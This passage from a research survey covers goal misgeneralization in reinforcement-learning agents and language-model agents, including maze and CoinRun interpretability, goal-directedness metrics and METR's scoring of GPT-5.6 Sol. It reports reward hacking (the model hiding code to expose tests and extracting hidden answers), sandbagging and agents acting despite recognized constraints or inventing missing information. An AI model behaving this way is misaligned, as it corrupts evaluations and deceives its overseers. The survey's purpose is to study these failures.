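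Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it, while an agent trying to move right should continue. Their agent continued in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. An agent with a 3% chance of stopping each time would continue in all 114 only about 3% of the time.

A goal of touching the wall once does not seem to fit the agent's behavior. An agent that remembered touching the wall would have no reason to stay, but this agent's network has no memory and receives one image at a time. Once the agent is past the wall, it has no record of having touched it, so with that goal it should turn around while the wall is still in view.

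The test doesn't distinguish "go right" from "reach the right-hand edge of the level", or from a habit of pressing right. A level that requires a detour to the left would help, because an agent that seeks the edge should take the detour, while one with only the habit should get stuck.

Similarly, a mouse that runs to the top-right corner of a maze may only have learned to go up. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In a maze without cheese, the network gave moving up a probability of more than 80%, which is consistent with either going up or heading for the corner. They also built a maze in which the route to the corner began with a step to the left, although the mouse could also go up. The network chose left with a probability of 96%, which is evidence that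 it was heading for the corner.

They also tested whether the mouse goes to the corner as a step toward the cheese, in which case it should head for the cheese after reaching the corner. When they placed the mouse in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, the network gave less than 10% probability to moving left, toward the cheese, and about 51% to moving down. This counts against the idea, but each of these tests used a single maze.

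### What the critic valued

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared its average estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A critic that had learned that the reward comes from the coin would give a low estimate at the end of a level with no coin.

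The critic and the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned different proxies. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor then moved the agent through the wall and away from that spot.

The actor and critic learned different proxies because they have different tasks, even though they share the convolutional network that processes the image and training uses the critic's estimates to correct the actor. The actor must learn which move is best in each situation, and in training that was usually a move to the right. The critic must learn which images come shortly before a reward, and the end wall was a reliable sign of that. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

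An experimenter who looked only at the critic would wrongly conclude that the agent was heading for the wall. The critic's forecasts were accurate near the wall throughout training, but its forecasts for the area beyond the wall are extrapolations because that area never appeared in training. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between the critic and the agent's behavior could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

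The researchers made attribution maps to see which parts of the image influence the critic. These maps show how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes stood out too. Because a buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, the direction of the influence was hard to interpret, and the researchers relied only on how strong it was. They conclude that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, but that the coin may still matter somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin gives stronger evidence, because it measures the effect of the whole object. Neither method shows what influences the actor.

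### Whether the network represents the coin

When an agent runs past a coin, its behavior often can't show whether it failed to detect the coin or detected it and ignored it. The network's activations, the numbers its units compute for a given image, can provide further evidence.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) addressed this question indirectly in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let an ordinary CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent when it was uncertain, and tested it on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent rarely handed over control near the coin, and most handovers came at the right-hand wall, where a training level would have ended.

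The researchers then trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One helper received the game image, and it called the expert in 11.4% of steps when there was a coin and never when there wasn't. The other received only activations from the original agent's network, and it called the expert more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin.

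This is plausible, since an agent that always finds the coin at the end of the level doesn't need to detect it. But the information may have been there without the helper learning to use it. A more direct test is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one feature from a network's activations. The choice of layer also matters, because information about the coin could be present early in the network and disappear before the layer the helper received.

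If no layer represented the coin, the agent would be like the one in the red-door thought experiment whose network discards the color blue, and its behavior could again count as goal misgeneralization under the looser definition but not the stricter one.

### When the mouse goes to the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that represents the cheese even though the mouse it controls often passes the cheese by. The network is one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks and has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze.

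They first tried to predict where the mouse would go. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner share a path up to a fork, which they call the decision square. They used only mazes with such a fork and with the cheese outside the training region. This excludes mazes in which the mouse would cross the cheese on its way to the corner, so they had little need to correct for the mouse touching the cheese by accident.

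The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 mazes. Always predicting "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model with three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

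The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these was larger. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most, and leaving it out reduced the model's accuracy to 75.9%. Leaving out either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, partly because those two are closely correlated.

The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising, because the mouse has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the tendency to pursue it. Their results for other networks make this less certain. When they fitted the same model to 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, straight-line distance had no effect or a slightly positive one in four of them. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

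These results make it hard to attribute a single goal to the mouse. It competently goes to the cheese in some mazes and toward the corner in others, depending partly on the layout. Even these two goals don't explain all its behavior. In some mazes it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and it sometimes stops short of the corner. In the research post that preceded the paper, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team says it was mistaken to assume early on that the agent had only these two goals. The team had at first dismissed the mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

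### Finding the cheese inside the network

One layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, activations are positive where the cheese is, and the positive area moves with the cheese.

To check that these channels affect behavior, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should make little difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the location was the same and in 40% when it was different. The channels therefore pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, but they seem to carry something else too, since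 the move sometimes changed even when the location was the same.

The researchers then set one activation in channel 55 to a large positive value and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, where the mouse often ignored the artificial signal just as it ignored real cheese.

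In these failures, the experimenters had put the signal into the network themselves, so the mouse must have gone elsewhere because something in the later layers gave the signal too little weight, not because the signal was missing. The same explanation probably applies when the mouse passes real cheese far from the corner, though one edited activation is only a rough copy of what real cheese produces.

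Mini and colleagues measured how well they could redirect the mouse by removing the cheese and calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to each target. In 13-by-13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.695 per move, a mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after pauses or wrong turns. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

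### Subtracting the cheese

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations at the mouse's starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. They called the difference the cheese vector and subtracted it at every later step:

A′ = A − (A_cheese − A_no cheese).

At the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares, A is different, so this result isn't guaranteed. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square. According to the earlier post, adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so not every disturbance of the layer has this effect.

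Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, and adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking. Both results make sense if the vector mainly controls whether the network detects cheese at that location, because a stronger signal would change nothing once the cheese is detected. The experiment shows that the mouse uses information about the cheese, but it doesn't isolate a part of the network that makes cheese a target.

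The team made a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects. This suggests the tendencies to seek the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate in the network, which fits the mouse's mixed behavior better than a single proxy goal would.

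The maze network and the CoinRun network may differ because of their training. The maze network had to find the cheese within a 25-square region, while the CoinRun network's coin was always in the same place. Mini and colleagues report that the two maze networks trained with smaller regions, one or two squares on a side, didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right region. Looking for cheese-tracking channels in those two networks would show whether they lack information about the cheese or have that information but don't act on it.

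A network may also have channels that respond to cheese in some layers but not in others. In the early layers, Trim and Grayston found channels that respond to walls, paths and, a little later, the mouse, but none that respond only to the cheese. An experimenter who stopped there could have concluded that the mouse doesn't see the cheese.

### Networks with several targets

A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarized in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, extended this work to a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. When the experimenter removed the locks and put each object in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. It had apparently learned the usual order as a proxy.

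The same channels in this network respond to all the objects at different strengths, and strongly negative activations mark the areas the agent still has to visit. When the experimenter set the activations for three of the four arms to zero, the agent always went to the remaining arm, even though nothing blocked the others. The agent still avoided the zeroed areas when the objects were shuffled between arms, so the edit acted on places rather than on particular objects.

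Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time. The thesis warns that such an edit may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses, because it pushes activations outside their usual range. Setting activations to zero gives better evidence, since zero is a normal value for them.

Probes could identify the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy from the third convolutional layer, but with only 20.4% accuracy, no better than chance, from the last layer. The agent clearly used this information, yet a probe of the last layer alone would have missed it. This is a reason for caution about the finding that the coin is missing from the CoinRun agent's activations, because that evidence comes from late in the network.

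Some networks also represent where the agent is going to move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The agent's network represents the routes the agent and the boxes will take, and the researchers tried to change those routes by editing the activations. In the third layer, edits based on trained probes made the agent take the chosen route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for edits based on random probes. For the boxes' routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

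Reading a network's planned route could help tell proxy goals apart. Suppose the routes to the cheese and the corner share their first ten steps. An observer couldn't tell the mouse's target from its moves until the fork, but could tell from the start if the planned route continued to the corner. This would work only for networks that plan routes, and the maze networks may not.

### What a representation leaves open

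An agent can represent an object without having it as a goal. The CoinRun agent has to detect monsters to avoid them, and a mouse could use the cheese as a landmark. Channel 55 may only hold the cheese's location, in which case changing it could redirect the mouse without showing why the mouse goes there. To find out how the network uses a represented object, the experimenter still has to change the representation and see whether the agent approaches the new location, avoids it or carries on as before.

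Evidence from inside a model can also change how we interpret behavior that looks like pursuit of a strange goal. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested VPT, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of recorded play and then from rewards. It usually begins by chopping down a tree. When the researchers put a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and kept him from moving, the agent punched him to death in about 30% of episodes.

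The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but they also say that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. A goal of attacking villagers doesn't explain the behavior well, because the agent lost interest when villagers were free to run away. The agent may be pursuing its usual goal of collecting wood and misreading the scene, or it may have learned a proxy goal of hitting any brown, upright thing under leaves, which happened to match trees in training. Comparing the network's activations for this villager, a tree and a villager in the open would help tell these apart. If the agent is misreading the scene, the network should represent the villager under the leaves much as it represents a tree.

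Random variation makes such cases harder to judge from a few episodes. When VPT had a choice between a tree and a block of diamond ore worth 20 times the reward, it went to the tree in one episode and the ore in the next. The researchers once saw it throw away the logs it needed for its next task, and then ran more than 500 episodes before it did so again.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes judging an agent's actions against both the real environment and what its network represents. By that standard, an agent whose network represents a tree where the villager stands is acting sensibly for the goal of collecting wood, but is wrong about its surroundings.

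## The same question in language-model agents

A language model produces text one piece at a time, based on the text it has received so far. It becomes an agent when software carries out the commands in its output, such as running a program or tapping a phone screen, and adds the results to its input. These agents can also fail because they lack skill or because they pursue a different goal, but several of the tests that work in mazes are hard to apply to them.

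Measuring path efficiency requires knowing the shortest path, which a program can calculate for a maze. Nobody can calculate the shortest way to fix a software bug, and many fixes may be acceptable. Skill is also harder to measure, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. Experimenters outside the company that built a model rarely know what it trained on, so they often can't tell which goals the training rewarded.

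Shah and colleagues ran into this last problem with InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If its training included few harmful questions, the model could have learned the proxy goal of giving informative answers. But the people who compared answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case the training rewarded the behavior, so the failure isn't goal misgeneralization. One of the model's developers guessed that the comparisons had been inconsistent on such questions, and Shah and colleagues don't settle whether this was goal misgeneralization.

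### "What's 6?"

An experimenter can avoid the problem by teaching the task in the prompt. Shah and colleagues did this in 2022 with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt contained ten example dialogues in which a person asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. The computer asks for the unknown values, then gives the answer.

In the test, expressions had between zero and three unknowns, and the prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables. The model handled expressions with one and three unknowns correctly, but it asked unnecessary questions when there were none. For 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the person replied "6", it correctly answered 8.

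The model could do the arithmetic, and its behavior fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". On expressions with one unknown, it stopped after one question, which rules out "always ask two questions". Only an expression with no unknowns can separate the remaining rule from the intended goal, as a distinguishing level does in a maze.

It is less clear that the rule should be called a goal. In every example, the computer's first line was a question, and the model may just have copied that opening. Orseau and colleagues would call such a fixed reaction a device. The case is historically interesting mainly because a mismatch between skill and intended behavior appeared without any reinforcement learning on the task.

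### Measuring the component skills first

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, replace the shortest path with an estimate of what the model itself could achieve. They test the skills that a task requires one at a time, then check whether the model uses them fully in the whole task. Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (E[R_model] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random]).

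E[R_model] is the model's average return on the whole task, E[R_random] is the return from random choices, and E[R_full] is the return the model should get if it fully used its measured skills. The formula resembles the affinity scale in Tree Gridworld, except that the top of the scale depends on the model.

Suppose random choices produce towers of blocks 15 cm high on average. One model measures blocks accurately enough to build 17 cm towers but builds them only 16 cm high, so its GD is 0.5. Another measures so poorly that it could reach only 15.8 cm, but it does reach that height, so its GD is 1 even though its towers are lower.

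The experiments take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model acts by writing commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b".

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the highest possible two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
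| Plan and Execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status message has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of four readings by about 0.4 cm. The model can take any number of readings.

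To estimate E[R_full] for Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues take the block heights from a real run and add errors that the model made when its only task was to estimate a height. They pick the two blocks that seem tallest with these errors included and record the true height of the tower those blocks would make. They repeat this 10,000 times, and use similar simulations for the other tasks.

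They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking any. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, far too close to show which block was taller.

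Models' goal-directedness did not match their performance in Plan and Execute. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built arrangements as well within the larger task as they did separately. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect when building was tested separately but no better than the others at the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

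The models' low scores were not due only to trouble with long inputs. Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the component tasks one after another without clearing the earlier text, and the models generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in the prompt to "really go for it" improved its results in Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below what its measured skills would have allowed.

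### Unused skill and other goals

A low GD score means that a model achieved less than its separate skills would predict, but it doesn't show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with taking many measurements. An experimenter could look for such a goal by calculating a proxy return that subtracts a small penalty for each measurement. If that return predicted when the models stopped measuring in new tasks, a goal of brevity would be a better explanation than a general lack of effort.

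The separate tests don't measure the skill of combining skills. Everitt and colleagues judged from the logs that the models nearly always had the right approach. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint to the prompt before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also excluded runs that a model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but excluding them removed some of the runs most likely to show incompetence.

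The estimate of skill can also be too low. If a model makes little effort on the component tests, E[R_full] falls and its GD rises. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* mentions research on sandbagging, in which a model underperforms during an evaluation, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. A model that sandbagged on the component tests could look fully goal-directed while hiding much of its skill.

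The measure also fails for very weak models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that definitions based on the best a model could do can't distinguish pursuing a goal from acting at random when the goal is beyond the model's reach. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, E[R_full] would equal E[R_random], and the score would be undefined.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

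Another approach is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that consistent errors correspond to systematic pursuit of a wrong objective, while inconsistent errors suggest behavior that serves no stable goal. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

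error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

For a multiple-choice question, one version of the calculation uses squared distances. Let y be a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, f the probabilities the model gives in one run, and f̄ their average over many runs. Then

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖².

Their main results use a logarithmic version, which gives the same general pattern. The table applies the squared version to four invented models answering a question with options A to D, where A is correct.

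| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C or D at random | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Any option at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A in 90% of runs, B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that is nearly always right has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure describes only the few errors it makes.

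Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about a model's willingness to accept shutdown or changes to its objectives, and 500 software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

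Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves could cause this. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support more. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers with any model.

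In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the earlier ones.

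### Bias without a wrong goal

The decomposition separates repeatable errors from unrepeatable ones, but it doesn't show whether an error comes from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just have learned a false fact. RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* and adds that a broken model with one fixed output would count as perfectly coherent.

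The software task has a further problem. Hägele and colleagues record whether each of a project's automated tests passes after the model has changed the code. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, then

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p).

Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so for a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. A model that writes different nonsense in every run and never passes a test scores 0, as does one that competently pursues the same wrong goal every time. An agent that repairs the bug in 70% of runs and skillfully does something else in the other 30% scores 0.7, although it may have pursued a clear goal in every run.

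As the models took more actions, total error and error-incoherence both generally rose, and this calculation doesn't explain away that trend. Over many tests, error-incoherence is an average of the pass rates, weighted toward the tests that fail most often, so the two increases together mean that many of the additional failures were intermittent. But the pass rates alone can't show what the models were trying to do in those failed runs.

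Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM replies that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability and is therefore weak evidence of what a capable system with a wrong goal would do.

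In a reply, the research team accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" but still concludes that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent and unlikely to reflect any stable goal. The experiments support the claim about inconsistency better than the claim about goals. To test the claim about goals, a researcher would have to list possible wrong goals and check whether any of them predicts the failed runs.

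### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator who knows that an agent met a test's requirements in an unintended way still has to decide how to score the run. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

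METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

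| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far above the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

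If runs in which the model cheats count as failures, the score measures how often the model completes the task as intended, so a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets the same score as one that couldn't solve them. If those runs count as successes, the score measures how often the model gets its result accepted by any means. Discarding the runs makes a model look too capable if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve.

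Breaking into a hidden test suite takes skill, so these runs are hardly examples of general incompetence, but they don't show whether the model had the skill for the intended task. Fixing the exploited bug and rerunning the task would provide a control, like removing the proxy target from a maze. If the model then solved the task, it already had the skill. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

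Whether the cheating was goal misgeneralization depends on what OpenAI's training rewarded, and METR's post doesn't include that information. If training sometimes rewarded similar exploits, the model was repeating rewarded behavior, as InstructGPT may have done. If training rewarded only honest solutions, "get the result accepted" would be a plausible proxy goal.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

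### Inability that looks like caution

In safety tests, a lack of skill can make an agent look safer than it is. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) evaluates agents that operate phones and records whether they act safely, act unsafely or do nothing useful at the decisive moment. To test the effect of weaker perception, the researchers removed the screenshots from the agents' input in 200 cases. The rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

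In the cases where the agents acted, the unsafe share hardly changed, at about 20% with screenshots (13.0 out of 64.7) and 18% without them (4.1 out of 23.0). Most of the apparent gain in safety came from agents no longer managing to do anything.

Models that performed better on phone tasks overall were also better at avoiding the third outcome, with a correlation of 0.906. But this outcome covers several problems, including misreading the screen, not knowing the app and formatting a command incorrectly, so it doesn't show why a particular agent failed. A few agents had asked the user for help, which could be a deliberate safe choice. Counting all 98 identifiable cases of this, out of 2,390, as safe didn't change the safety ranking of the models.

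*AgentAbstain* (2026) draws a similar distinction among agents that should have refrained from acting. It separates awareness failures, in which the agent doesn't recognize a constraint, from compliance failures, in which the agent recognizes the constraint and acts anyway. It describes several cases in which a model identified the problem and then reasoned that it should act anyway. In these cases, the model didn't simply fail to notice the problem, at least if its written reasoning reflects what led to its action. *AgentAbstain* also warns against crediting an agent with caution when it stopped only because a tool returned an error.

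Sorting failures by reading records of the agents' actions is easier on a large scale, but the results depend on the judge. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures by agents that sometimes needed to ask a person for information. One category covers wrong tool use and another faulty reasoning. A third, called "alignment", includes redefining the goal from the start, but also inventing missing information or submitting work despite evidence that it was wrong.

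The judge's labels agreed closely when it repeated the classification (κ = 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it could have made the same mistakes each time. An agent that invents a missing file may be trying to finish the task by any means, or it may fail to recognize that it can ask for the file. Giving it the file, or telling it that it can ask, would distinguish these explanations better than classifying the same record again.
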